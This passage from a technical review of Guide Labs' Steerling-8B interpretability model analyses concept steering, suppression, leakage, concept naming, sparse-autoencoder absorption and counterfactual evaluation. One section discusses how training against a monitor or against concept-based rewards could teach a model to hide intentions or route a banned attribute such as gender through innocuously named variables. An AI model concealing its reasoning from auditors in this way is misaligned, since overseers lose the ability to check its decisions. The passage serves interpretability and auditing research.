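The design of the concept layer makes this diagnosis plausible. The network f, which sets the activations, has different parameters from the directions K. The concept loss trains f on ordinary text, and teacher forcing helps train K_c to promote suitable words. Pretraining does not directly train f to detect K_c when someone adds it several layers earlier, so f can detect a concept well in text, and K_c can promote suitable words, without f reliably responding to K_c.

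The remedy was to train that link during the second stage of training, which used 150 billion tokens. Chunk labels were too coarse for this, because the model has to know at which positions it should respond. The developers prepared about 400 million tokens with concept labels on individual tokens, injected the labelled concept at those positions and added two losses. The first rewards the model for activating the injected concept:

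L_respond = −(1/|I|) Σ_t log k_{c,t}

Here I is the set of positions with an injection, and k_{c,t} is the activation of concept c at position t. The loss is 4.6 for an activation of 0.01 and only 0.1 for an activation of 0.9, so it has the strongest effect on concepts that don't respond at all.

An active concept could still promote filler words, and the other loss deals with that:

L_express = −(1/|I|) Σ_t log P_t(T_c)

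P_t(T_c) is the total probability the model assigns at position t to T_c, a set of words characteristic of the concept. The developers chose these words by their lift, which is a word's frequency in passages labelled with the concept divided by its frequency in the whole corpus. A word that makes up 0.2% of the tokens in passages labelled with the concept and 0.01% of all tokens has a lift of 20.

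The model went through this dataset four times near the start of the second stage. During these phases, the developers kept the ordinary language modelling loss but switched off the concept, reconstruction and independence losses.

To isolate the effect, they ran a shorter version of the second stage, with 10 billion tokens, both with and without the steering phases:

| Steered text from | Concept | Quality | Combined |
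|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Short second stage, no steering phases | 1.208 | 0.989 | 1.088 |
| Short second stage with steering phases | 1.244 | 1.139 | 1.189 |
| Full second stage with steering phases | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Most of the gain in the concept score, 0.136 out of 0.172 in the short run, came from further training without steering. The steering phases added only 0.036, a difference small enough that another sample of concepts might reverse it. They clearly improved the quality of the writing, which rose by 0.150. This fits the idea that the model had learned to handle an injected direction. Scores on five ordinary benchmarks barely changed, so the training did little harm to the model's other abilities.

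The modest effect on the concept score is surprising, because Madsen and colleagues also report that the model now activates the target concept after a single injection at strength 1. The internal response apparently improved much more than the concept's presence in the text, possibly because the injected direction already affected the words by other routes.

The full run ended with a lower combined score than the short one. The four passes covered about 1.6 billion tokens, and the model then trained on nearly a hundred times as much ordinary data, so some of the effect may have faded. The full run also used a different mixture of texts, with more code. Instruction training, which came afterwards, did not include the steering losses.

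The final steering score of 1.148 is close to the 1.156 for prompting, but the prompting score was measured on the pretrained model. The second stage raised average benchmark results by ten percentage points, and a more capable model may well also follow a description in its prompt better, so we can't tell whether steering caught up without a new prompting score. The comparison of the two checkpoints also doesn't include a new figure for the fraction of concepts that don't respond to steering.

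### Two readings of the improvement

On a favourable reading, Guide Labs' definition of inherent interpretability would lead us to expect both the failure and the repair. Its validity condition limits the definition to interventions that training has covered. Pretraining did not cover injections, so the definition did not apply to them at that stage. The second stage did cover them, and afterwards adding a concept's direction more often activated the concept and brought it into the text. A developer who wants to control the model has no reason to mind that this link had to be trained.

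The less favourable reading is that the attributions alone would not have revealed that steering could fail. The attribution formula was the same throughout. The pretrained model's contributions already added up exactly, and its Concept Contribution was already 0.851, when a third of the tested concepts did not respond to their own directions. Ismail and colleagues had written of the original design that changing activations means "directly editing the internal variables that determine the output". This is correct for the last step, but readers could easily take it as a promise about steering in general. They could take the technical report's summary the same way, because Madsen and colleagues write there that amplifying or suppressing a concept changes behaviour, without mentioning the concepts that failed to respond.

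The steering losses also train the model only on states that contain an injected vector. This could teach f to respond to the vector when it is injected without changing the vector's role in ordinary text. Steering would then work better, but an attribution for an ordinary answer would be no more informative than before.

The favourable reading seems right for control, but the improvement adds little to explanation, because an explanation concerns outputs that nobody steered. A better experiment for explanation would take passages in which a concept became active without steering, remove the concept in an earlier layer, let the model finish the text, and compare the result with the concept's contribution. Leaving some concepts out of the steering phases would also help. If those concepts became responsive too, the model would have learned a general connection between its directions and its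 detectors, not just a reaction to the vectors used in those phases.

Injecting random directions of the same length, and directions that researchers have fitted to an ordinary model, would also be useful. Madsen and colleagues argue that their directions suit steering better because the model computes with them, whereas a fitted direction is only an estimate. The published tests compare steering only with prompting and with no steering, so they don't show whether this advantage exists or how large it is.

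### Why suppression needed a gate

Steering away from a concept is harder than just reversing the sign. Madsen and colleagues inject the direction with a negative strength and also correct the logits at the end. The obvious correction subtracts the concept's effect on every token v, multiplied by a suppression strength s:

ℓ_v → ℓ_v − s(e_c · W_v)

Subtracting a concept's contribution lowers the logits of tokens that the concept promotes, but it also raises the logits of tokens that the concept works against, because its contribution to those is negative. When Madsen and colleagues suppressed a concept for academic and commercial publishing in this way, the model started to favour unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints".

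The earlier example shows how this happens. Concept 2 has the direction (0.6, 0.8), and its dot product with token B's output row, (1, −1), is −0.2. A new token D has the output row (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the concept's direction. B and D both have a logit of 1.0, so they are equally likely. Suppressing the concept with strength 5 raises B's logit to 2.0 and leaves D's unchanged, which makes B 2.7 times as likely as D, although neither token has anything to do with the concept.

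The solution is to pass the dot product through a ReLU, so that the correction affects only tokens that the concept promotes:

ℓ_v → ℓ_v − s · ReLU(e_c · W_v)

B then keeps its logit of 1.0 and stays level with D.

According to the attribution, concept 2 contributed −0.1 to B's logit, so removing the concept should raise that logit by 0.1. Subtracting the concept with a strength of 0.5, which equals its activation, has this effect. A strength of 5 subtracts ten times as much, so the side effect is also ten times as large, and B's logit rises by 1. The gate is necessary because keeping a topic out of the text usually requires subtracting much more than the concept's activation.

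With the gate, however, the edit no longer corresponds to removing the concept's contribution. The formula doesn't contain the concept's activation, so it penalises the same words by the same amounts at every position, whether or not the concept is active there. The edit is in effect a weighted list of discouraged words. It may work well for keeping a model off a subject. But if the subject disappears, that doesn't show the concept was responsible for it, because such a list could have the same effect on a model without a concept layer.

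Nguyen describes a more direct method, which removes the concept's activation in the concept layer before it can affect the logits. In the example, a landlord refuses to return a tenant's deposit, and the concept to remove is tenant-landlord law. This method comes much closer to testing the concept's contribution, provided that the program doesn't restore the removed part through the residual. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) applies suppression to harmful outputs, where it matters a good deal whether the edit removed a cause or only blocked some words.

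### Removing the residual

When Guide Labs removed the residual from the finished model, performance on several benchmarks changed only slightly. A smaller model trained without a residual did noticeably worse, so the residual seems to matter more during training than afterwards.

Training with parts of the residual dropped had prepared the model for the residual's absence, whereas a concept injected by steering was new to the pretrained model. In both cases, the model handled an intervention to the extent that training had included something like it.

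The experiment doesn't show how much the known concepts contribute, since the discovered ones stayed in place. Many benchmarks also depend only on which of a few answers gets the highest score, so the logits can change a great deal without affecting the result. Comparing the full probability distributions with and without the residual would be more sensitive.

A useful next step would be to remove only the known concepts. This should be a fair test, because the pretraining settings include 10% dropout for the known concepts too. A large drop in performance would show that the model depends on these named concepts. A small drop would mean that the discovered concepts and the residual can maintain most of the performance without them, so attributions to known concepts would deserve much less weight.

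### When later layers compensate

In models without a concept layer, removing a component can have much less effect than its direct contribution suggests. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used prompts that tested factual recall, such as which sport Honus Wagner played professionally (baseball).

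They measured the importance of each attention layer and each MLP in two ways. The first was direct logit attribution, with the average over the whole vocabulary subtracted so that raising every token's score equally did not count towards a layer's importance. The second was ablation, in which they replaced the layer's output with its output on a different prompt, ran the rest of the model and recorded the change in the top token's logit. They used 15 replacement prompts because the effect of any single one was noisy.

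McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, ablating a layer changed the logit by less than the layer's direct contribution to it, even though ablation removes both that contribution and the information the layer passes to later layers. The two measures were only weakly correlated except in the late layers, where little computation remains that could react to the change.

To find out why, they recalculated every layer's direct contribution after each ablation. When they removed the output of attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed considerably more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. The contributions of the other later attention layers hardly changed. Many of the later MLPs had been lowering the top token's logit, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

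In an example with invented numbers, an attention layer directly adds 3.0 to a logit. Removing the layer raises a later attention layer's contribution from 0.5 to 1.5 and the MLPs' contribution from −1.5 to −0.8. The logit therefore falls by 3.0 − 1.0 − 0.7 = 1.3, less than half of the removed layer's direct contribution.

Both numbers are correct. The layer supplied 3.0 in the original run, and the logit would have been only 1.3 lower without it. Philosophers call a similar situation preemption, where one cause produces an effect that a backup would otherwise have produced. For example, mains electricity lights a hospital's operating theatre even if a generator would have kept the lights on during a power cut. Likewise, a component can have contributed to the output even if ablating it has little effect, and a large contribution doesn't prove that the output depended on it.

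The Chinchilla model compensated in this way even though it was trained without dropout, so the effect isn't just a result of dropout deliberately teaching a network to manage without some of its parts. The experiments removed whole layers, and the effect may be weaker or stronger for single concepts. McGrath and colleagues describe their first examples as largely anecdotal, but the mismatch between the measures appears across the full set of prompts. They also leave open whether the later attention layer only makes up for the missing logit or also restores the information that the removed layer would have passed on.

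Only the linear output layer follows Steerling-8B's concept layer, so the model cannot compensate for a removed concept later in the same pass. On the next pass, the model recomputes every activation from the updated text. If someone suppresses "quiet" at one position, the model may therefore express the same idea at another position through a related concept. When a concept is injected into an earlier layer, every later attention block and MLP can respond to it within the same pass. Some concepts may have been unresponsive because later layers cancelled the injected direction, although nobody has checked this.

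In some cases, estimates and ablations agree reasonably well. They did for the late layers in McGrath and colleagues' own results. When Ameisen and colleagues tested attribution graphs, influence scores also ranked features in roughly the same order as ablation did. This agreement supports using estimates to shortlist important features. It gives less support to a claim that a concept accounts for 40% of an answer, because the ranking can be good even when the estimated sizes are far off.

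### Starting from the change in behaviour

Most of these experiments start with a concept and look for its effects. Another approach starts with two different behaviours and looks for the concept that has to change to get from one to the other. *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, by Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, illustrates this with a hypothetical model that reads short biographies and predicts whether each person earns a six-figure salary. The model outputs yes for lawyers and doctors and no for painters and teachers. For occupations in between, such as accountants, it is more likely to output yes if the biography appears to describe a man.

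Changing the gender in the biography would then change the answer for an accountant but not for a lawyer. A gender concept could be equally active in both biographies and contribute equally to the word "yes", but that contribution can change the answer only when the two answers are close.

Goyal and colleagues use this idea to define when a concept differentiates two behaviours. Replacing the concept's value with the value from an example of the other behaviour must sometimes switch the behaviour, and replacing any other single concept's value must never do so. They train a small layer on top of a model's activations to find such concepts without labels. On artificial data with two known factors, mixed linearly, the learned concepts had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones, compared with 0.76 for a simple autoencoder. With a more complicated mixture, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.67.

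The method assumes that changing a single concept can be enough to change the behaviour, which nobody can verify for a real model whose true concepts are unknown. The swaps in the definition are also made in a simplified model of the behaviour, so researchers would still have to make them in the language model itself. But the definition requires the right kind of evidence about a choice between two answers.

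### Training on the explanation

In a Hacker News discussion of Guide Labs' model release, a commenter called in-silico objected to the loss that trains activations to match concept labels. The commenter argued that this loss might make the model look interpretable without giving the concepts any causal effect on its decisions. The comment refers to "The Most Forbidden Technique", an essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz that warns against training a model on the same signals that people use to inspect it. For example, if training penalises a model whenever a monitor detects a bad intention, the model may learn to hide the intention instead of giving it up.

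Guide Labs answers that the concepts are part of the calculation. In the same discussion, adebayoj argues that the developers know which concepts the model relies on for any piece of text, and can reduce an unwanted output by turning down the relevant concept. This answer refutes the literal form of the objection, because training on labels cannot remove an active concept from the sum that produces the logits.

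A weaker version of the objection still holds. The concept loss trains a variable to detect its concept, but a variable can do this very well without having much influence on the model's output. Guide Labs report that Steerling-8B detects known concepts with an AUC of 96.2%, meaning that in about 96% of cases it gives a higher score to a passage that contains a concept than to one that doesn't. This is a good result, but it measures recognition rather than influence. A variable for "medical advice" could recognise such passages almost perfectly while the discovered concepts or the residual determine what the advice is. The steering failures show that a variable can detect a concept well even when the concept's direction doesn't steer the output as intended.

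The comparison with the forbidden technique is only partly fair. Training against a monitor can reward a model for hiding what it is doing. Steerling-8B's labels describe the topics and tone of its training texts, and the concept loss rewards it for reporting them accurately, so it has little incentive to mislabel a passage about sport. Deliberate concealment is therefore a smaller worry than the possibility that the model satisfies the concept loss with variables it makes little use of.

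This could change if developers start to reward a model for using particular concepts. Madsen and colleagues suggest that future rewards could depend on both what a model writes and "which concepts it uses to decide". Suppose a reward discourages a hiring model from using a concept for gender. The model could stop using information about gender, or it could keep using it through a discovered concept, the residual or a variable with a harmless name. The list of known concepts would show no use of gender in either case, so an auditor could no longer treat it as independent evidence. The auditor would have to change the gender in the application and see whether the decision changed.

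## Whether the names describe what the variables carry

Editing a concept can change a logit by exactly the predicted amount even if the concept has the wrong name. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" variable that also carries information about gender.

Suppose a model has to choose between "he" and "she" in two football reports, one on a men's match and one on a women's match. Both reports are entirely about sport, but the concept "sports" has an activation of 0.9 in the first and 0.7 in the second. If each unit of activation adds 1.5 to the lead of "he" over "she", the concept contributes 1.35 in the first report and 1.05 in the second. Setting the activation to zero would remove exactly these amounts. But the difference of 0.3 comes from the players' gender, and the attribution lists it under "sports".

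### Information that a name leaves out

Researchers call this extra information "leakage." In 2021, Margeloiu and collaborators found it in models that learn the concepts and the final task together, since this training favors concept variables that carry any information useful for the task. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that training the concepts first, without the task, isn't enough to prevent leakage.

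Researchers trained a small network to score images of handwritten digits on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using data with no 4s or 5s in it. The correct label was always "no", so the labels contained no information about whether a digit was odd or even. A second network received only the two scores, yet told odd digits from even ones with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

This worked because the scores were probabilities, which depend on how close an image is to the network's boundary for the concept. A 9 may score higher on "is a 4" than a 0 does, although neither is a 4. The "is a 4" score correlated at −0.72 with the main direction along which the images varied, and that direction alone predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes the scores as a projection of the data onto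 fewer dimensions, which keeps some of the data's structure. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even meaningless concepts, made from random boundaries, leaked information, and that the leakage grew with the number of concepts.

Another possible remedy is to add an unlabelled variable to hold information that the labels don't cover. Mahinpei and colleagues tried this on a task that depended on three independent yes-or-no facts, with labels for only two of them. Without the extra variable, the two labelled variables also carried the missing fact. The model reached an AUC of 0.999, while a network given the true labels for those two facts reached only 0.875. Adding the extra variable did not solve the problem, because it did not pick up the missing fact consistently from one run to the next and sometimes carried information about the labelled facts instead. The leakage also distorted the attributions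 by making one labelled concept appear more important than it was in the true rule.

Making the variables uncorrelated did not stop leakage either. In another test on digits, Mahinpei and colleagues could still predict each of three concepts from any of the variables, including those that training had matched to a different concept.

Steerling-8B has counterparts to all three remedies: teacher forcing, discovered concepts and the independence loss. Its output layer is also linear, so leaked information can only strengthen or weaken a concept's fixed direction, whereas the second digit network could combine the scores in much more complicated ways. This should limit leakage, but the model can still combine many small adjustments across its 33,732 known concepts. Madsen and colleagues also phased out teacher forcing, lowering its probability from 50% to zero during the second stage of training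 and leaving it at zero during instruction training. After that, the language modelling loss could again push activations to carry extra information, and only the concept loss kept them tied to their labels.

The model's AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts doesn't rule out leakage. In the football example, suppose every passage on another subject has a "sports" activation below 0.3. The variable then separates sport from other subjects perfectly and still reveals the players' gender. A better test would try to predict gender from the activation using only passages about sport. None of the four interpretability metrics that Madsen and colleagues track does this. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) approaches the problem through information theory, which offers measures that can also detect dependence a correlation misses.

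Some researchers defend leakage, as in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026). Mahinpei and colleagues' own results suggest one argument for it, since leakage made predictions much more accurate when the list of concepts was incomplete. Leakage may therefore be worthwhile for someone who only needs accurate predictions, but it is bad for an auditor who wants to know whether a decision used gender.

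### Testing the concept library on people

Steerling-8B's names come from Atlas, Guide Labs' annotation system. Mistral Small 3.1, the language model that also judged the steering tests, attached about 500 million short tags to 44 million passages. Software grouped the 14 million distinct tags by similarity into 80,000 clusters. Mistral Small then rated the clusters for coherence and wrote a name and a description for each one that passed. Guide Labs merged near-duplicates and added about 126 labels for tone, demographic references and alignment.

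A language model can write a fluent name for a meaningless cluster and then approve the name when asked to evaluate it. Madsen and colleagues therefore asked nine people to annotate 100 concepts sampled from different subject areas. For each concept, the annotators saw only a list of its most characteristic words, selected by lift. They wrote a name for each list and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly the words formed a recognisable concept.

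The average rating was 3.52. Annotators found a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses, and judged the word list borderline in 27% and incoherent or noisy in 17%. They agreed only moderately, which is understandable because the lists were short and came from many technical fields.

In the second phase, eight annotators rated how well different names fitted the word lists for 34 of the concepts. They didn't know where the names came from, and nobody rated a name they had written.

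| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas, written by the language model | 3.98 | 205 |
| Another annotator | 3.50 | 402 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 | 205 |
| A nearby concept in the subject classification | 2.08 | 205 |
| Deliberately generic filler | 1.62 | 8 |

Including wrong names makes this a much better test than asking people whether a name sounds reasonable. The Atlas names also did well even though the language model had named the clusters from their tags, without using these word lists. But this doesn't show that the language model names concepts better than people do, because it had 50 to 100 tags for each cluster, while the annotators had to work from a list of words, sometimes in fields they may not have known well.

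The larger limitation is that the study compares names with words in the training text. No annotator saw an activation or a concept direction from Steerling-8B. Shuffling the names among the model's variables would make every attribution misleading but would not change the study's results. Madsen and colleagues present the study as their check on the interpretation condition, but it covers only half of that condition. It shows that many of the names describe real patterns in text, but does not test whether the variables represent those patterns.

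The variables also depend on the annotator model, which labelled the training text with concepts from the library. Mistral rated the relevance of the annotator's labels at 2.94 out of 5 on average, on passages held back from the annotator's training, compared with 3.50 for labels derived directly from the tags. A score of 3 means a concept is moderately present, and 2 means the link is weak or tangential. People gave somewhat higher ratings than Mistral on small matched samples. Still, a variable trained on loose labels may learn a broader concept than its name suggests.

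### Comparing names with concept directions

Known Concept Alignment, another of Madsen and colleagues' metrics, does use the model. For each sampled concept, they multiply its direction by the output layer and list the tokens it promotes most. Mistral then rates from 1 to 5 how well the list matches the concept's name and description. A score of 4 means the tokens mostly represent the concept, and 3 means a significant number are off-topic.

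The average score was 3.73 after pretraining, 3.77 after the second stage and 3.81 after instruction training. A typical direction therefore seems to promote mostly suitable words, with some noise. The averages don't show how many concepts have a poor match, which matters to someone relying on a particular concept. It would also help to know how the judge scores wrong names, as in the human study. The judge is the same language model that wrote most of the names, so it may score them higher than another judge would.

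In the most informative test, on a smaller model, alignment reached about 3.7 when teacher forcing continued but only 2.6 when it faded out, with no difference in language ability.

In both versions, the contributions and the residual add up exactly to every logit. A user could not tell from the sum or the quality of the text that one model's names fit its directions much worse. The difference probably arises because teacher forcing adds the "sports" direction whenever a passage has the "sports" label, so the language modelling loss trains that direction to promote words from such passages. Without teacher forcing, the model's own activations determine which text each direction is trained on, whether or not those activations match the names.

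Alignment didn't fall when Steerling-8B later trained without any teacher forcing. Perhaps the labels matter most while the directions are forming. The learning rate was also falling to zero during the second stage, which would have limited any later drift. The steering phases may have helped too, because one of their losses rewards the model for promoting a concept's characteristic words after the concept's direction is injected. Madsen and colleagues say that no training objective directly supervises alignment. This is fair for pretraining, but the steering loss comes close to rewarding what the judge scores, so the later scores are less independent evidence.

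They also found that alignment improves with scale, mainly with the amount of training data, but it is unclear how far it will improve. One curve fitted to the smaller diffusion models levels off at 3.92 out of 5, with a 90% interval from about 3.8 to 5. More training could therefore leave the names about as accurate as they are now or make them nearly perfect.

Alignment measures only what a direction promotes, so it can't detect leakage in the activation. The "sports" direction in the football example could promote "match", "league" and "goal" and score a 5 even if its activation varied with the players' gender.

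### Overlap between known and discovered concepts

The independence loss penalises overlap between the two groups. To calculate it, Madsen and colleagues take the sums k̂ and û at M masked positions and subtract each one's average, which gives two tables of numbers, Φ and Ψ. The loss is

L_indep = ‖ΨᵀΦ‖² / (d²(M − 1))

where d is the length of the hidden state and ‖·‖² adds up the squares of all the entries. Each entry of ΨᵀΦ reflects the covariance between one number in û and one in k̂.

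The loss rose from 1.546 to 2.863 during instruction training. (Madsen and colleagues call this a decrease in their text, but they also describe more overlap, which agrees with the increase in their table.) They suggest, but haven't tested, that the concepts in an assistant's answer may differ from those in the surrounding text more than is usual in ordinary documents, which could make them harder to predict.

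The size of the rise is hard to interpret because the loss uses covariance, not correlation. If k̂ and û both became 17% longer at every position and nothing else changed, the loss would rise by a factor of about 1.85, the increase Madsen and colleagues measured. The loss is also larger when a batch has more masked positions, even if the overlap is the same. A correlation would avoid both problems and show more clearly whether the two groups had come to share more information.

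Madsen and colleagues defend a linear measure on the grounds that the output layer is linear. If every covariance is zero, the contributions of the known and discovered groups to a logit don't rise and fall together. This is useful for attribution, but it isn't enough to make the names accurate. Suppose a number in k̂ takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and a number in û is 0 when the first number is 0 and 1 otherwise. Their covariance is zero, yet the first number determines the second. Mahinpei and colleagues' uncorrelated variables leaked information despite a similar safeguard.

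The independence loss also can't correct a known concept that carries too much information, because training reduces the overlap between known and discovered concepts by adjusting only the discovered ones. If "sports" carries information about gender, the loss discourages the discovered concepts from carrying it too, but leaves it in "sports". A perfect score therefore wouldn't rule out the kind of leakage that Madsen and colleagues use as their example.

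### Names written after training

Steerling-8B's discovered concepts get their names only after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) names each concept by listing the tokens it promotes most and looking for a common theme. Its examples include British spellings, typing errors, broken Unicode characters and words for "you" in six languages.

Guide Labs also calculated a coherence score from the model's representations. Most discovered concepts scored around 0.20–0.30, compared with 0.35–0.45 for known ones. A language model gave both groups similar ratings for crispness, mostly 7 or 8 out of 10. But it based its ratings on the concepts' names and top tokens, and the names of the discovered concepts came from those same tokens. The high ratings show that the tokens have a recognisable theme, but not when the concept is active. For example,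 a concept that promotes British spellings might be active mainly in legal documents or in news about London.

With sparse autoencoders, researchers more often start from the texts that activate a feature. A person can't do this for a whole dictionary, which typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, according to *DECODE* (2026). *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) credits Bills and collaborators with the standard automated approach, which they first used on neurons. One language model reads texts that activate the feature and writes a description. A second model uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in other texts, and the accuracy of its predictions is the description's score.

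The score depends heavily on which texts the test includes. Suppose a feature is active only in reports about women's football, but its description is "sports". On 50 such reports and 50 recipes, the description predicts every case correctly. If reports about men's football replace the recipes, the description wrongly predicts activity in those too, so it is right about only half the texts. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) therefore treats a description as a hypothesis and recommends testing it on new positive examples and on difficult negative ones, such as the men's football reports. The survey also describes a test for "descriptive collision", which checks whether the same description fits unrelated features equally well.

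Researchers can also write new texts that fit the description and check whether they activate the feature. This catches descriptions that are broader than what the feature detects. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) uses intruder detection, which needs no description. A rater tries to find the one text that doesn't belong with the others. Success shows that the texts that activate the feature have something in common, but not that the feature's published name describes it.

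Researchers have questioned whether the scores are reliable, and *AbsTopK* (2025) leaves them out of its evaluation for that reason. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines structural shortcuts in the evaluation data that could allow a scorer to do well without using the explanation. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers still lack a settled criterion for deciding whether a feature captures a human concept.

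### Splitting and absorption

Even an accurate description can mislead if the dictionary divides concepts differently from the model. In feature splitting, a concept that has one feature in a small dictionary has several in a larger one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of "punctuation marks" splitting into commas, periods and question marks. The larger dictionary may then have no feature for punctuation in general, even if that is what the model uses. When features are ranked by their contributions over a passage, each narrower feature can rank low even though punctuation as a whole contributes a lot.

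*A is for Absorption* (2024), by Chanin and collaborators, detects splitting with classifiers limited to a fixed number of features. In one autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 models, a classifier for words beginning with L became much more accurate when it could use two features instead of one, which suggests that the concept had split. A classifier for words beginning with N barely improved. Splitting was more common in autoencoders that allow fewer active features. Sometimes the features that a concept splits into don't correspond to any sensible distinction. *DECODE* calls this "incoherent splitting" and describes two features that respond to arbitrary subsets of mathematical terms. A description such as "mathematical terms" would fit both features, so it couldn't explain why one was active and the other wasn't.

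In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate in some cases it should cover because more specific features cover them instead. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Representing "short" with both features takes two activations, but one is enough if the "short" feature's direction also includes the information that the word starts with S. Training favors using fewer activations, so the "starts with S" feature may be active for most S-words but not for "short".

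Suppose a word's first letter contributes 0.8 to some logit and the rest of the word's representation contributes 0.3. After absorption, the attribution gives 1.1 to "short" and nothing to "starts with S". The total and the predicted effect of removing the "short" feature are both correct, but most of that feature's contribution comes from the first letter, which its name doesn't describe.

Absorption can also make a name too broad. In an example from *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025), a dictionary has one feature for India and another for Asia except India. The second would probably be named "Asia", since every text that activates it is about Asia. Testing the name on only those texts would not reveal the gap, but testing it on a new text about India would.

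SAEBench, a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, measures absorption as the share of cases that a concept's main feature misses but another feature covers. If this happens for three out of ten words starting with S, the score is 30%. Chanin and collaborators found more absorption in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features. This is a problem for attribution, because those same settings produce the short lists of specific concepts that make an explanation easy to read.

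Specific concepts can also disappear into a general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the example of apple, banana and pear merging into a single direction for fruit. Suppose k specific concepts are present, training charges λ for each active feature, and leaving out a specific concept adds α² to the reconstruction error. Separate features then cost kλ, and the shared feature costs λ + kα². The shared feature is cheaper when

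λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With three fruits and α = 0.5, this happens once λ exceeds 0.375. In all 30 settings that Zhang and colleagues tested on artificial data, the formula predicted the switch to within 15%. In these cases, training replaces the specific concepts because that is the solution with the lowest training loss, so longer training wouldn't bring them back.

Changing the training objective can reduce splitting and absorption. *C²R* (2026) traces both to objectives that consider each example separately, and reduces them by encouraging the autoencoder to choose features consistently across examples. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) disrupts the patterns of words that occur together, and reports less absorption in a small Pythia model and in Gemma 2 2B. However, the usual absorption tests rely on the first letters of words, where the right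 answer is always clear. It is much harder to say when a feature for "quiet" should be active in a hotel review, so a low absorption score doesn't guarantee that such a feature is active whenever it should be.

Labels give Steerling-8B's known concepts some protection against a general concept staying inactive when a more specific one is active. If a passage is labelled with both "hotels" and "boutique hotels", the concept loss penalises the model for leaving either one inactive. But the annotator limits how many labels a passage can have, so it may omit the general concept when several specific ones fit, and training would then teach the model to omit it too. Guide Labs could check for this by counting how often a general concept is missing from the labels, and how often from the activations, when one of its more specific concepts is present.

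## Changing the concept in the text and watching the output

Another way to find out whether a concept matters is to edit the input text and leave the model unchanged. In the hotel example, we could delete the statement that the Harbour is quiet, run the model again and see which hotel it recommends. This works even for closed models, and it tests whether different facts would have led to a different answer, which many users want to know. The hard part is changing one concept without changing others.

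### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept C on a model's output f as

CaCE = E[f | do(C = 1)] − E[f | do(C = 0)]

E is an average over many inputs, and "do" means an experimenter sets the concept's value instead of picking inputs that happen to have it.

They show why this matters with pictures of coloured bars. They trained a network to tell vertical bars from horizontal ones. In the training data, 90% of the vertical bars were green and 90% of the horizontal ones were red, but the network learned to ignore colour. Repainting a bar didn't change the network's output, so the causal effect of colour was zero. Someone who only observed the network would have concluded that colour had an effect. If the network outputs 1 for vertical and 0 for horizontal, its average output is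 0.9 for green bars and 0.1 for red ones, though the whole difference comes from orientation. TCAV, a widely used method that measures how sensitive a network is to a concept's direction, gave colour the maximum score of 1.0.

This is confounding, which is common in text. If most hotels with sea views are also quiet, comparing descriptions with and without "quiet" will mix some of the view's effect into the estimated effect of quietness.

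### Restaurant reviews with one aspect changed

Changing one thing in a text without changing the rest is harder than changing the colour of a bar, so for *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to do it. The workers edited 2,299 restaurant reviews, changing what each said about the food, service, ambiance or noise and leaving the rest as it was. For example, they might edit "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" to make the waiter friendly or to remove any mention of the waiter. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five people checked each edit, and in 99% of the edits a majority agreed that the aspect had its intended value.

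For a review x and its edited version x′, the concept's effect on the model is f(x′) − f(x). An explanation method has to predict this effect without access to x′, and its error is the average distance between its predictions and the measured effects.

The main tests used BERT, a small language model, trained to predict star ratings. The best method overall was a simple baseline that found another review with the desired combination of aspects and compared the model's outputs for the two reviews. Only two of six established methods matched it on any of three distance measures, and TCAV was not one of the two.

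The reviews also show how far the model's behaviour differs from people's:

| Aspect changed from negative to positive | Change in people's star rating | Change in BERT's star rating |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues call the two sets of effects well aligned. Both sets rank in the same order, but service affected the model's rating about 45% more than it affected people's. A faithful explanation of BERT has to give the model's effect, 1.42, even though the human effect, 0.98, would look more sensible.

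### Texts from a known causal model

*Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023), by Yair Gat and collaborators, replaced the human editors with a language model. On the restaurant reviews, the model's edits predicted effects better than matching, which means finding a similar existing text. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) found that matching did better on a newer benchmark.

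They first write down a causal model, such as one in which a nurse's gender influences their department, and both influence their risk of violence at work. A program draws values for all the concepts, and GPT-4o turns them into an interview. To make the counterfactual, the program changes one concept, recalculates everything that depends on it, and has GPT-4o rewrite the interview with the same persona, template and random factors. Two other datasets contain descriptions of symptoms and personal statements by job applicants.

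The researchers tested explanations of five models. In the table, an error of 0 is perfect. "Correct order" is how often a method correctly ranks two concept changes by their effect, and guessing would score about 0.5.

| Method | Error | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, using a model trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
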